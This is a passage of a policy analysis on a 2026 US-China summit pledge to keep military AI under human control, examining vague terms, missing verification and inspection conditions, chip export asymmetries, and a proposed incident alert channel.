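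VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account was vaguer than Bessent's. According to the Xinhua wording in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

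The two accounts are compatible, but an inspector couldn't use either as a rule. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. If one officer approves 500 drone attacks in the morning and AI chooses the targets in the afternoon, a human has still been involved. Bessent's word "major" is similarly vague. North Korea's oral promise on sampling in 2008 caused trouble for the same reason, although in that case Washington had given something in return.

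Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had much reason to hand that decision to a machine, so the promise could hold without inspectors. Governments have more reason to remove humans from other military operations, where doing so can save time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organization, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents.

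On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. No details followed about their content or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was a change for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China lead. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) had described him as rejecting guardrails in public while his officials discussed them.

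#### The conditions compared

| Condition | What existed by the end of November 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interest | Both leaders' statements that AI carries risks | A limit that both governments publicly want |
| Agreed terms | A general principle of human control | Definitions of human involvement and of a serious incident |
| Baseline declaration | None announced | A list of chips, data centers or military systems |
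| Access | A planned exchange on testing methods | Any right to inspect |
| Verifier | None named | A body that both sides accept |
| Response | A planned channel for alerts | Agreed steps after an alert or a breach |

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work, and Centrum.cz pointed out that they had published no rules and no way of checking them. These omissions are unsurprising so soon after a summit, but they will be hard to fix because AI in military operations is close to the category that Harack and colleagues found least verifiable. A limit on training in data centers would be easier to check, but the two governments haven't announced one.

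The two countries are symmetrical in that both have leading AI developers and powerful armies, and each fears what the other may build. But they are unequal in chips. Bessent said China was probably many years behind in building its own, and days before the Shenzhen summit the US government moved to restrict Chinese access further, including through rented data centers abroad. A limit set near current American levels of computing would give China room to catch up, while freezing each country at its current level would preserve the American lead.

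Chip restrictions also make inspection riskier for China. A complete list of its chips would help Washington find out which ones had arrived illegally, and from whom. China could reasonably fear that if it disclosed its chips under a safety agreement, it would then lose its suppliers. The United States might first have to promise not to use the list to enforce its export rules, which would be politically difficult, or accept a count that concealed where the chips came from.

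China has no obvious third party to rely on for checks in the United States. The signatories of the White House Accord have until December 31 to hire an outside auditor, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, but these auditors have no duty to report to Beijing. Trump has also declared that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes an international inspectorate unlikely for now but doesn't rule out a bilateral scheme.

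The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the Shenzhen meeting, and that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The easiest gap for them to fill is in the incident channel. They could define a serious incident, name the offices that send and receive alerts, and set a deadline for answering questions without admitting an inspector to a data center. Each side could also partly check the other's compliance from public reports. If Beijing first learned from the newspapers of another attack like the one on Hugging Face, it would know that no alert had come.
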